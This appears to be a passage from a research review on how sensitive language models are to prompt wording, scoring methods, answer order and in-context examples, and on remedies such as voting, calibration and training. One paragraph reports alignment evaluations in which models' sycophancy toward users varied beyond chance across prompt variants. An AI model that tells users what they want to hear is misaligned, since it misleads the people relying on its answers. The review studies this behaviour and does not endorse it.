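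Romanou and colleagues ran each version of each question only once, so their measure of brittleness includes random variation between runs. They describe their prompt component as an upper limit, but the size of the overestimate is unclear. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), differences between repeated runs explained only about 1% of the variance in results, but that figure seems to cover differences in overall score between whole runs. An answer that flipped in one run would fall into the quarter of the variance that the analysis left unexplained.

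### How much of the effect comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact*, attribute much of the reported sensitivity to rigid scoring. They tested seven models, four of them small and open-weight, on six benchmarks, with 12 templates (the fixed text around each question) per benchmark. The templates differed in how they worded the instructions and whether they labelled the answer options with letters or numbers.

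For multiple-choice questions, the rigid method counted the option to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer. In the alternative method, the model wrote a reply, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, given the question and the correct answer, judged whether the reply matched.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy under the rigid method ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Random guessing among four options would give 25%, so with the worst template the method was probably no longer measuring what the model knew. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. For the same four open-weight models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 with the rigid method to 0.92 with the judge.

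The improvement was smaller on other tests. On GPQA, the correlation for those four models rose from 0.15 to 0.50, so their order still depended heavily on the template. Hua and colleagues report a correlation of 0.90 on GPQA for all seven models, but that includes three stronger models, which make the ranking easier to reproduce.

The two methods also differ in how the model responds. The rigid method never lets it write an answer, whereas the judge assesses a written reply, so part of the gain may come from a better way of asking the question rather than from better marking. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the models wrote out their answers under both methods. The rule-based software could recognise equivalent expressions, and it gave a rank correlation of 0.96, the same as the judge. So a model judge isn't essential if the rules accept every correct way of writing the answer.

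Answers to individual questions sometimes changed between templates even when average accuracy was stable. Hua and colleagues had people mark the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Only 73% of the questions got the same mark under every template, with 86% on ARC-Challenge and 52% on GPQA. On ARC-Challenge, one question in seven changed between right and wrong at least once, even though Gemma-2-9B's overall accuracy with the judge hardly moved. Hua and colleagues present these figures as evidence that templates have little effect. That reading has some merit, because agreement across all 12 templates is a strict test. If a model had a 97% chance of being right under each template, independently, it would be right under all 12 only 69% of the time. But a stable average doesn't help someone who asks a question once, in their own words, because their wording may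 be one that gets a wrong answer.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) gives an example of a scoring error that looks like sensitivity. On MMLU, accuracy under four prompt variants ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%, and the prompts accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the average score. A fifth variant left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so the models wrote longer replies, and many were cut off before they reached an answer. Messing excluded this variant because it did not ask for the same kind of answer. Including it and marking the cut-off replies as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance to 70%.

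Messing's 2.7% is compatible with the brittleness score of more than a half that Romanou and colleagues report for MMLU, because the two figures measure different things. Messing's figure is a share of the uncertainty in the average score, where flips in opposite directions cancel. In the four-question table, 0.043 of the 0.109 within questions comes from some wordings being worse overall, and the other 0.066 comes from particular combinations of question and wording. With thousands of questions, that second component almost disappears from the average, but it still affects each user.

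If a prompt's wording lowers scores overall, adding more questions doesn't remove that effect from the average. Messing showed this with model judges that compared pairs of chatbot replies. With 2,000 comparisons, a margin of error calculated from one judge and one prompt contained the true value only 78% of the time instead of the intended 95%, because the extra data had narrowed the margin around a slightly wrong value. Spreading the same number of model calls over several wordings reduces this problem.

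A model judge that replaces rigid scoring rules may itself be sensitive to prompt wording. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 judges by giving each the same item under two differently worded instructions. They measured how often the two verdicts matched, then compared that rate with how often the verdicts matched when the instruction stayed the same. Rewording lowered agreement by an average of 5.7 percentage points when judges decided whether a statement was true, and by 18.1 points when they rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. Most of the mismatched coherence ratings differed by only one point on the scale. Grouping the ratings into high and low reduced the loss to 7.4 percentage points.

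These results do not overturn those of Hua and colleagues, whose judge was given the correct answer and only had to compare responses with it. The judges in JudgeSense had to decide whether a statement was true without a reference answer. Hua and colleagues also repeated the ARC-Challenge test with GPT-4o-mini as judge and got nearly identical accuracies. A judge is likely to be a larger source of error where no answer key exists, for example when rating the quality of irrigation advice.

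Romanou et al. and Hua et al. largely agree that paraphrasing a prompt has little effect on scores. In Brittlebench, the worst paraphrase lowered scores by at most 1.2 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and the six open-weight models, but by more for GPT-5. In Hua et al.'s test on ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation across templates was between 0.5 and 2 points once the judge scored the answers. We can't infer much from either result about more careful paraphrasing by people, because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases in both studies and may have tidied up the language.

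The two studies differ mainly in what they changed. Hua and colleagues varied the instructions around a question but left the question intact, so their results can't show that typing errors or stray quotation marks inside it are harmless. Brittlebench covers those changes. Its models wrote out their answers to multiple-choice questions, so the objection to comparing option probabilities doesn't apply, though the objection to rigid extraction might. The remaining large drops came from heavy damage to the text and, in the smaller models, from padding. Marking a sample of those replies by hand would show how many of the answers were really wrong.

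### The decision and its format

Some applications need the right format as well as the right answer. If a program opens a valve based on the model's reply, a correct answer in the wrong format is a failure. Formatting errors and wrong answers have different remedies, so it helps to measure them separately.

In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury tested eight open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model sorted 4,000 news items into four categories. For each item, it had to give the category, a supporting quotation and three key phrases in JSON, a structured format that other programs can read. The researchers worded the instructions in four ways and ran each version three times.

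With the original instructions, 98.6% of the replies from Qwen2.5-7B contained readable JSON. With two of the three paraphrases, only about 31% did. Yet the model chose the same category as before in 94% to 95% of cases. In one example it correctly labelled a story as sport but left out the brackets around the list of key phrases, which made the reply unreadable to a program. Counting every unreadable reply as wrong would have made it look as if the model's ability to classify news had collapsed.

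Mistral-7B and Hermes-3 largely avoided this problem, producing readable JSON at least 96% of the time with every version of the instructions. These are small models, and larger ones may do better. Developers can avoid much of the problem by using software that forces the output into a valid format, or by asking the model again when its reply is unreadable.

After a paraphrase, Olmo-3-7B's category matched the original in only 20% to 35% of cases, so it seemed sensitive in both respects. But when Maiti and Chowdhury gave it the original instructions three times, it produced the same category in all three runs for only 34% of items. Most of its apparent sensitivity to wording could therefore be ordinary variation between runs, or replies in which the software found no category. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same category in all three runs for 98% of items, and its JSON was readable in all three runs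 for 98% as well, so chance does not explain its trouble with the two paraphrases.

### Repeats of the unchanged prompt

Chance alone can make a rewording seem to affect a model's performance, especially when a test has few questions. The risk also grows with the number of rewordings tested, because some of them will stand out by luck.

In 2026, participants in a training programme for AI safety research ran alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as people intend, on 14 models. They tested for honesty, attempts to persuade and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Each test had only two or three base prompts, but they ran every base prompt 20 times and each of 26 variations four times. The scores changed in no consistent pattern across models or tests. The repeated runs let the researchers check whether the scores changed more than they would by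 chance, rather than treating every change as an effect of the wording. In the sycophancy test, the changes were larger than chance would produce for almost every model, while the results for honesty and persuasion were less clear. With so few base prompts, even the sycophancy result may not hold for other questions.

Bellibatlu and colleagues built the control into their measure by subtracting a judge's agreement with itself from its agreement across wordings. For a yes-or-no verdict, the expected loss of agreement is the square of the change in probability. If a rewording moves the chance of "yes" from 60% to 40%, agreement falls by only 0.2², or 4 percentage points. With greedy decoding, the same rewording would reverse every verdict. A small loss of agreement can mean either that the wording hardly matters or that random variation is masking its effect.

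When Bellibatlu and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate coherence through a direct connection, for example, its ratings matched 99.8% of the time when the instructions were identical and 79.2% of the time when they were reworded, a loss of 20.6 points. They then ran the same items through an agent harness, which sent them in batches of 50 and gave no control over the temperature, and the figures fell to 68.4% and 56.0%. The loss shrank to 12.4 points even though the ratings had become much less reliable. They therefore draw no conclusion about wording from any judge whose ratings match less than 90% of the time on identical instructions.

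## How steady reasoning models are, and what makes models steadier

Many of the largest effects so far came from small models, or from bigger ones that answered with little or no reasoning. A long chain of thought could plausibly make answers steadier. If a model first copies the farmer's figures into a list and then subtracts the rain, it works mainly from that list, which will look much the same however the prompt is worded. But every extra token is another point at which a near-tie can resolve differently. In Brittlebench, a chain of thought barely reduced the accuracy Claude Opus 4.5 lost to garbled text.

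### Eight reasoning models on the LSAT

US law schools select students partly by the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), a multiple-choice exam in logical reasoning and reading comprehension. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models from 2025 on the 1,037 questions from ten past tests, using three prompts. The minimal prompt only asked for the answer. The structured prompt told the model that it was an LSAT instructor with a perfect score and gave it a method to follow, which included giving a reason for rejecting each wrong option. The third prompt told the model to reply with a single letter, though the model could still reason before replying.

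| Model | Minimal | Structured | Letter only | Equivalence tests passed, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 97.8% | 98.2% | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.9% | 8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 96.5% | 97.0% | 5 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.3% | 93.2% | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.9% | 56.6% | 0 |
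| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 61.7% | 62.7% | 0 |

The last two are small models that DeepSeek trained to imitate the chains of thought of DeepSeek-R1. No model's overall accuracy differed significantly between prompts, and the biggest gap among the six larger models was 0.8 points. GPT-5 scored 97.3% when Ku asked it the same questions again for a separate experiment, so scores could differ more between two runs than they did between any two prompts.

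Ku also used a test from April 2025, which is too recent for any of the models to have seen in training. Kimi K2 Thinking got all 77 questions right with the minimal prompt, and DeepSeek-R1 did the same with each of the other two prompts. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 53.2% with the minimal prompt and 70.1% with the letter-only prompt, a statistically significant difference. On the 1,037 questions, the letter-only prompt had no such advantage, and the minimal prompt did slightly better.

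### What an equivalence test adds

An ordinary significance test assumes that two prompts work equally well and looks for evidence against that assumption. If it finds none, the prompts may be equally good, or the test may have had too few questions to detect a difference. An equivalence test instead assumes that the true difference is at least some margin, here 2 percentage points in either direction. The prompts count as equivalent only if the data rule this out, which means the 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely between −2 and +2 points.

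Another of Ku's experiments, which shuffled the answer options, shows how the two kinds of test can disagree. GPT-5 got three questions right only in the original order and two only in the shuffled order. The 8-billion-parameter model got 130 right only in the original order and 129 only in the shuffled one. Both scores therefore changed by exactly one question. But the uncertainty depends on how many answers changed in either direction. If b and c are those two counts and n is the number of questions, then when b and c are nearly equal

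standard error of the difference ≈ √(b + c) / n

For GPT-5, the standard error is √5 / 1,037, or 0.22 points, which gives a 90% interval of about −0.5 to +0.3. For the small model, it is √259 / 1,037, or 1.55 points, which gives an interval of about −2.7 to +2.5. Neither difference is statistically significant, but only GPT-5 passes the equivalence test.

The small model's 259 changes amount to a quarter of the exam, even though its score stayed nearly constant. Shuffling probably caused few of them. When Ku asked every question five times, this model gave the same answer each time on only 45% of questions, compared with 93% for GPT-5.

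The LSAT results are good evidence that instructions, personas and option order matter little to strong reasoning models on this kind of question. They are weaker evidence about rewording in general, because the text of each question stayed the same. The exam is also easy for these models, so few of their answers are near-ties. A harder task could produce more. A margin of 2 points is also wide for a model that gets 1.2% of questions wrong, since a loss of 1.5 points would fall within the margin but more than double the model's errors.

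### What the thinking phase contributes

Users could switch off the thinking phase only in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Without it, GPT-5 fell from 98.8% to 95.5% on the larger set, and Claude Opus 4 fell from 97.9% to 95.4%. Claude Opus 4 lost 3.9 points in logical reasoning but only 0.2 in reading comprehension. On the 77 newer questions, GPT-5 lost 5.2 points (four questions) and Claude Opus 4 lost 7.8 (six questions).

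Thinking made these models more accurate, but Ku compared only accuracy, so the comparison doesn't show whether thinking also made them less sensitive to the prompt. Testing that would require comparing all three prompts with thinking on and off. The two small models wrote full chains of thought and still changed many answers, so reasoning at length is not enough to make a model steady.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences*, the study with the dilemma of the dog and the watercolour in the rain, gives more direct evidence on steadiness. The researchers put each of 285 dilemmas to a model four times at several levels of thinking effort. Turning thinking on raised the share of dilemmas on which MiniMax M3 avoided contradicting itself from 25% to 84%. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 65% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 5 became slightly less consistent, dropping from 88% to 85%.

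GPT-5.6 Sol was 92% consistent both without thinking and with maximum thinking, but its choices differed. It put the person or animal first in 31% of replies without thinking and in 2.5% with the maximum. The consistency figures come from repeating an unchanged prompt, so they measure random variation. A model that strongly prefers one option over the others should also be less affected by rewording, but the researchers did not test that at higher effort.

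Their paraphrase check found no reliable shift in four models, but it used each model's lowest thinking setting, and its confidence intervals were wide. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the share of replies that put the person or animal first changed by −3.0 points after paraphrasing (95% interval −6.3 to +0.3). For Jev 1.13, a model that returns a choice instead of text, the interval ran from −22.3 to +9.8. The check could have missed a real shift of several points, and none of the four models would pass an equivalence test with Ku's margin.

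### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how consistently models answer questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Its 544 prompts are grouped into families of four related questions. The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. One of the weaker models scored 18.6%.

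If a model is right with probability p on each try and the tries are independent, it is right on all k tries with probability p^k. At p = 0.97, that is 89% for four tries but only 61% for 16. Family pass^4, the measure Kelly and colleagues use, appears to require 16 correct tries, four at each of the four prompts.

The five best models did far better than 61% because their mistakes clustered. About 3% of their answers were wrong, and all of those errors fell within about 14% of the families. Affected families averaged three or four wrong answers out of 16.

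We would expect errors to cluster, since a model that has trouble reading a neon sign once will tend to have trouble with it again. This clustering means that developers can't judge a model's reliability from single-try accuracy alone. Suppose a model is always right on 90% of the families and right 70% of the time on the others. Its average accuracy is 97%, and it is right on all 16 tries in 90% of the families. A model with the same average but evenly spread errors would be right on all 16 tries in 61% of them.

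The test measures reliability more broadly than prompt sensitivity, because its variants are related questions, not necessarily paraphrases. Kelly and colleagues also chose prompts partly for how surprising a failure would be, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so the 86% is a poor estimate for written advice. It may also become outdated quickly. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that the leading models made significant progress on the test in the preceding six months.

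*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports a similar comparison across 21 models, varying only the wording. On GSM8K, the median model scored 93.8%. It was right under every wording on 77.8% of the problems and under at least one wording on 97.8%. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, it scored 49.3%, and was right under every wording on 18.5% of the questions and under at least one on 76.6%. Random variation between runs probably explains some of the gap between the "every wording" and "at least one wording" figures. Still, a model that solves nearly every problem in some wording clearly has most of the ability it needs.

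### Medical questions

Unstable answers could do serious harm in medicine, but *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) provides little evidence about current models. Alkaeed tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three medical models on 100 questions from a medical exam benchmark. GPT-3.5 gave a valid response 99.2% of the time with the original text, 96.1% with synonyms swapped in and 94.2% with changes to the sentence structure. The other models showed similar drops. In one example, restructuring the prompt changed a correct diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease to pulmonary oedema.

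Alkaeed concludes that minor changes of phrasing can produce harmful output. The diagnosis example supports this, but the figures don't show how often it happens. A response can count as valid without being correct, and the study's other main scores measure how closely a reply resembles a reference text. Alkaeed acknowledges that such scores can miss a "not" or the wrong stage of a disease. Some edits also changed the meaning, such as replacing "auscultation" (listening to sounds inside the body) with "stethoscope". None of the models was a reasoning model, and GPT-3.5 dates from 2022.

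### Averaging over several prompts

The most direct remedy is to ask the question in several wordings and take the most common answer. This makes answers steadier, including wrong ones. Suppose a model answers the farmer correctly in 75% of wordings and names the same wrong day in the rest. A vote over five randomly chosen wordings is right 90% of the time. If the model is right in only 25% of wordings, the vote is right 10% of the time, and at 50% voting makes no difference.

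*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* reports results for 21 models on reworded GSM8K problems. When the median model got a problem wrong in its standard wording, it was right under most of the wordings in 28% of cases, and a majority vote across wordings could correct those errors. A vote would also turn some correct answers to the standard wording into wrong ones. A developer who switches from one wording to a vote should therefore expect steadier results, but perhaps only a small rise in the average score.

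Ku tested a related method, self-consistency, which repeats one prompt and takes a majority vote. With five answers per question, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 97.3% to 99.0%. The vote corrected 18 of the about 28 questions GPT-5 got wrong on its first answer and spoiled none, which doesn't fit Ku's description of the leading models' errors as deterministic and resistant to voting. For the 8-billion-parameter model, voting corrected 99 answers and spoiled 48, raising accuracy by 5 points.

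Voting fails when most of the answers share an error. For those cases, Ku trained a small model on 209 questions with official explanations to score the reasoning behind each answer, then picked the highest-scoring of five answers. On the 77-question test, this raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 51.9% to 63.6%, compared with 55.8% for voting. The two methods differ by six questions, which is too few to tell reliably which is better.

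Voting across five wordings takes five times as many model calls as asking once. The method also needs answers that software can count, such as a letter or a day of the week. It can also discard the best reply. If the farmer has left out the soil reading, the model may answer "Saturday" to four wordings and ask how dry the soil was in response to the fifth. The vote then returns "Saturday", and the farmer never sees the question.

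### Rewriting the input

Another approach is to clean up the prompt before the model answers it. A system can do this for every request, for example by correcting typos and putting the figures in a fixed order. Or a developer can search once for a set of instructions that works well and reuse it. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam (Sadrieh, 2026), describes several search methods. One of them, COPLE, replaces influential words in the instructions one at a time and checks the effect on a batch of sample tasks. Another, BATprompt, damages the input and has the model revise the instructions until they work despite the damage.

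The gain from rewriting prompts varies with the task. Wahle found that rephrasing instructions improved performance by about 6% on average, but better performance does not necessarily mean less sensitivity to wording. Searching for one best prompt also has a limit, because instructions that help with one question can hurt with another. Sadrieh found that a single template was rarely the best or the worst for all examples. On average, particular combinations of template and example accounted for 54% of the variability in results for individual examples, and for more than 70% on two language-understanding tests.

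Rewriting each request adds a model call, while a search has to start again whenever the task changes. The greater danger is that an automatic rewriter changes the meaning before the answering model sees the request, as when it turns "auscultation" into "stethoscope". It could also change the farmer's "the field" to "the east field", removing the ambiguity that should have prompted a question. Keeping the original text in the prompt with the rewrite would at least give the model a chance to detect such changes.

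### Calibration

Calibration corrects a model's tendency to favour certain answers whatever the question. In contextual calibration, a developer first replaces the question with a placeholder such as "N/A" and records the probability b(i) that the model gives each answer i. Any preference that appears must come from the prompt's format or from the model's habits. In its simplest form, the method then divides the probabilities for the real question by these values and rescales them to add up to 1:

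calibrated p(i) = [p(i) / b(i)] / Σ_j [p(j) / b(j)]

Suppose the model gives "Friday" 0.6 and "Saturday" 0.4 when there is no question, and 0.55 and 0.45 for the farmer's request. Dividing the second pair by the first gives 0.92 for Friday and 1.125 for Saturday. These rescale to 0.45 and 0.55, so the answer changes to Saturday. A similar method, PriDe, estimates a model's preference for particular option letters by shuffling the options on a few sample questions.

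Removing a bias can raise accuracy by no more than the bias lowered it. That could be a lot for a small model such as Qwen3-1.7B, whose MMLU accuracy varied by 15 points with the position of the correct answer. For GPT-5 on the LSAT, shuffling the options changed whether the answer was right on only five of 1,037 questions, so there is little left to correct.

The estimate takes only a few extra calls for each prompt format, but developers have to repeat it whenever the format changes. They also need the probabilities of the possible answers, which not every commercial service provides. Those probabilities are less useful with a reasoning model, because its chain of thought has usually determined the answer before the model writes "Friday", so it is too late to correct the last token.

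### Training on many wordings

The remedies described so far don't change the model's parameters, so the sensitivity returns when a developer stops using those remedies. Training can reduce the sensitivity itself. Sadrieh compared several training methods on four models from two families.

The simplest method is to train on several paraphrases of each instruction instead of one. This gave the highest accuracy but didn't reliably make answers to individual examples steadier. Two other methods add a penalty during training. Consistency regularisation penalises the model when two wordings of an example produce different output probabilities, and contrastive alignment uses a penalty that pulls the hidden states of equivalent prompts together. Both of these could improve consistency on the kind of data used for training, but the benefits did not carry over to the test data.

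Sadrieh's own methods address conflicts between different wordings of the same training example. Training calculates a gradient for each wording, which gives the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would most improve the answer. The gradients for two wordings can have opposite directions for the same parameter. Sadrieh found that at least two wordings conflicted in this way for 57% of the parameters being trained, and that taking a plain average of the gradients cancelled out about a fifth of their size.

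Suppose four wordings produce changes of +0.6, +0.5, +0.4 and −0.3 to a parameter. The plain average is +0.3. Prompt-TIES first discards the smallest changes, then finds the majority direction for each parameter and averages only the changes in that direction. If all four changes remain after the first step, it averages the three positive ones to get +0.5. A variant, Prompt-DARE, discards changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate, then applies the same majority rule.

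When training could adjust all of a model's parameters, these methods nearly halved the variance across wordings for individual examples, with little loss of overall accuracy. This variance matters to someone asking a single question. We don't yet know whether the reduction holds for the largest reasoning models, which are far bigger than the ones Sadrieh trained.

This kind of training requires access to the model's parameters and a separate gradient for each wording, so in practice developers have to do it. Users then benefit without making extra calls to the model. But a model trained only on paraphrases isn't trained to change its answer when the soil reading is removed from the prompt, and developers would need to test for that separately.

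## What examples in the prompt can and cannot teach

Sometimes the solved examples in a prompt only show the model which familiar task to carry out, although the name "in-context learning" suggests that they teach it something new. The difference matters when the examples are few, wrong or one-sided.

### One prompt, three sets of labels

Suppose the farmer wants to sort field notes by whether they call for water, and gives a model this prompt:

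```
Leaves rolled by noon, soil dusty a spade deep -> irrigate
Puddles between the rows -> wait
Soil crumbles and won't form a ball -> irrigate
Steady rain since Tuesday -> wait
Cracks opening along the rows ->
```

The model should answer "irrigate", but a correct answer doesn't show how the model reached it. The model may have worked out the rule from the four examples. Or it may know from training that cracked soil needs water, and have used the examples only to learn that the answer should be one of two words.

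Changing the labels in the examples shows whether a model is learning the mapping from them or relying on prior knowledge. If a farmer writes "wait" after notes about dry conditions and "irrigate" after notes about wet ones, the examples and the model's prior knowledge support opposite answers. If the labels are arbitrary, such as "foo" and "bar", their meanings don't help, so the model has to get the mapping from the prompt.

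*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways a model can use the examples in a prompt. In task recognition, the model identifies a task it already knows, even if the examples are labeled wrongly, and applies what it learned in training. In task learning, it picks up a mapping from inputs to labels that was not in its training. In tests of GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT, task recognition alone gave useful accuracy but did not improve with model size or more examples. Task learning appeared in larger models and kept improving as examples were added.

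In the same year, Wei and colleagues reported in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) that only large models followed flipped labels. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, reproduced this pattern within one model family and measured the two influences separately. Their prompts had twelve examples, on distinctions such as animals against food, with either the natural labels or the same labels swapped. The margin is the log probability of the label the examples imply minus that of the other label, much like the score gap between "Saturday" and "Friday". If R is the pull of the examples and P the pull of the words' usual meaning, then

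natural margin = R + P  
flipped margin = R − P

| Qwen3 model | Pull of examples (R) | Pull of word meaning (P) | Flipped margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.72 | 1.58 | +0.14 |
| 4 billion | 2.87 | 2.52 | +0.35 |
| 8 billion | 3.90 | 2.85 | +1.05 |

Even the smallest model learned from the examples, but the meaning of the label words cancelled the effect. In the largest model, the margin with flipped labels is 1.05, which makes the label implied by the examples about three times as probable as the other. With natural labels, it is over 800 times as probable.

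Factors other than model size also affect whether examples can teach a model flipped labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters learned flipped labels on tasks that depended on understanding the supplied text. But *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that examples alone worked very badly on a puzzle about whether a route returns to its starting point, once "Yes" and "No" were swapped. Further training on the flipped task worked much better.

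### Copying, fitting and selecting

Researchers have proposed several accounts of how a model uses examples in its prompt, the simplest of which is copying. An induction head is an attention mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes whatever followed it more likely to come next. If "sandy loam" followed "east field" earlier in the prompt, an induction head makes "sandy loam" more likely the next time "east field" appears.

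A model can't label the note about cracks by exact copying, because that note is new. Gao and Gao traced how three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters go from matching words to matching meanings. In the farmer's prompt, attention heads in the middle layers would store the class of each note, such as "dry", at the position of its label. Heads in the upper layers would then compare the class of the new note with the stored classes and copy the labels that match. Disabling twenty of these upper heads in Qwen3-4B lowered the margin by 0.74, while disabling twenty random heads from the same layers changed it by 0.02.

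This lookup depends on repeated labels. Qwen3-4B gave the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60% to 80% with two, and 96% with six. The upper heads mostly contribute little until some label in the prompt has appeared twice. In small transformers that Gao and Gao trained from scratch, this delay appeared only when the training data made unrepeated labels an unreliable guide. That may be why models trained on ordinary text show it, since a word after an arrow in such text usually isn't part of a labelling scheme.

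A second account compares in-context learning to gradient descent, the method that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Suppose the prompt states that maize used 14 mm of water in two days and 21 mm in three, and asks about four days. A straight line through zero, y = wx, fits these figures. Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent on the squared error changes w by η Σ x_i y_i, where η is the step size. The prediction for a new x is then

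ŷ = η Σ_i y_i (x_i · x)

With η = 1/(2² + 3²) = 1/13, this gives (14 × 2 × 4 + 21 × 3 × 4)/13 = 28 mm, the right answer. The formula is also structured like an attention calculation, because it adds up the known answers y_i, each weighted by how its x_i relates to the new x. A model could therefore carry out the step while reading the prompt, without changing its parameters.

*When Context Sticks* (2026) describes experiments by Garg and colleagues in which small transformers, trained only on input–output pairs, learned linear functions and decision trees from the prompt about as well as methods designed for those tasks. It is less clear whether models trained on ordinary text learn this way. Gao and Gao found no step resembling a gradient update, but they studied only how models sort short sentences into two classes.

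The Bayesian account, from *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), treats the model as choosing among tasks it met in training. If θ stands for a possible task, and (x_i, y_i) for the examples, then

p(y | x, examples) = Σ_θ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | examples)  
p(θ | examples) ∝ p(θ) × Π_i p(y_i | x_i, θ)

The first line averages the answers under each possible task, weighted by the task's probability. The second starts with p(θ), the task's probability before any examples, and multiplies it by how well the task fits each example.

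Suppose a model initially considers normal sorting 999 times as likely as flipped sorting, and each example is nine times as probable under the task it fits as under the other. After k flipped examples, the odds of flipped sorting are 9^k/999. The probability of flipped sorting is 42% after three examples and 87% after four, so the model changes its answer quite suddenly. If half the labels are right and half wrong, the factors cancel and normal sorting remains 999 times as likely.

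*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) tested a belief-updating model of this sort on flipped labels for financial news. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with a language model's behaviour on data not used for fitting, but other mechanisms could produce a similar curve. The accounts are also compatible, because the Bayesian formula describes what a language model computes, and copying or gradient-like steps could be how it computes it. However, we would expect different failures under each account.

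| Account | Few examples | Wrong labels | Unrepresentative examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Little to match, so the lookup may not start | Copied to similar cases | Labels that never appear are hard to produce |
| Gradient-like fitting | A rough fit | Each error shifts the fit in proportion | The fit extends to cases where it may not hold |
| Bayesian selection | Prior knowledge decides | Scattered errors cancel, consistent ones change the task | The model may select another task that fits equally well |

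### Wrong and one-sided labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the labels in examples with random ones and found that accuracy barely fell across 12 models, including GPT-3. They concluded that examples help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format. One reason, based on the Bayesian calculation, is that random errors tend to cancel. But the finding concerns tasks the models could already recognise. If the labels were arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar", assigning them at random would leave the models nothing to learn.

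Giving every example the same label has a much larger effect. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) showed six models (0.8 to 8 billion parameters) eight examples all labelled "cat", then asked them to label descriptions of dogs. None scored above 12%. Qwen3-8B scored 86% with balanced labels, 42% when seven of the eight labels were "cat", and 0% when all eight were. Some of the other models' drops are weaker evidence of lost ability. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, got only 51% of the dogs right with balanced labels, and its score varied widely depending on the examples.

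Liu also replaced the labels with a mixture of five nonsense words. Four models then put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu considers this inconsistent with the Bayesian account, because varied nonsense should be uninformative. Whether it is uninformative depends on the range of possible tasks. "Answer with one of the words already used as a label" is a plausible task in ordinary text, and a Bayesian learner could select it.

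In Llama-3.2-1B, the right answer could almost always be read from the middle layers before the upper layers overrode it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) examines a related gap between what models encode and what they use.

These were base models, which have not been further trained to act as chatbots. Instruction-trained models also dropped 52 to 87 points when given the examples as plain text. Putting the examples in the chat format that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was trained on reduced its drop to 18 points, but the benefit varied across model families.

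Larger models are not necessarily more robust to wrong labels in the prompt's examples. Their ability to follow flipped labels helps when the prompt's author flipped them on purpose, but it can also lead them to follow labels that were flipped by mistake. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) argues, from theory and experiments, that larger models take in more features of the examples, so noise distracts them more easily.

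### Order and number

*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) showed that reordering the examples in a prompt could change a model's accuracy from near the best known to the level of random guessing. An order that worked well for one model did not work well for another.

Later work has found smaller average effects from the order of examples. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models ten sets of examples, each in ten orders. The standard deviation of accuracy was 2.0 percentage points across orders and 2.3 across sets, so order mattered nearly as much as the choice of examples. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a standard deviation of 2.0 implies a gap of about 6 points between the best and worst of ten orders. GPT-5 nano was slightly more sensitive to order than to the choice of examples. The order that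 worked best on one set of maths problems did no better than a random order on another.

When Gao and Gao shuffled the examples, the mean margin between the two labels stayed the same, but on half the prompts the margin moved by more than 1, enough to change the odds between the labels by a factor of 2.7. The attention heads that copy labels give more weight to recent examples. Another group of heads makes the latest label less likely, and without them the model tends to repeat it.

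Adding examples usually helps, up to a point. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) cites earlier findings that, even when hundreds of examples are available, using fewer may give the best result. This may be partly because attention is limited. In Qwen3-4B, one of the copying heads gave 18% of its attention to six matching examples and 19% to nine, so the extra examples mostly divided the same attention into smaller shares.

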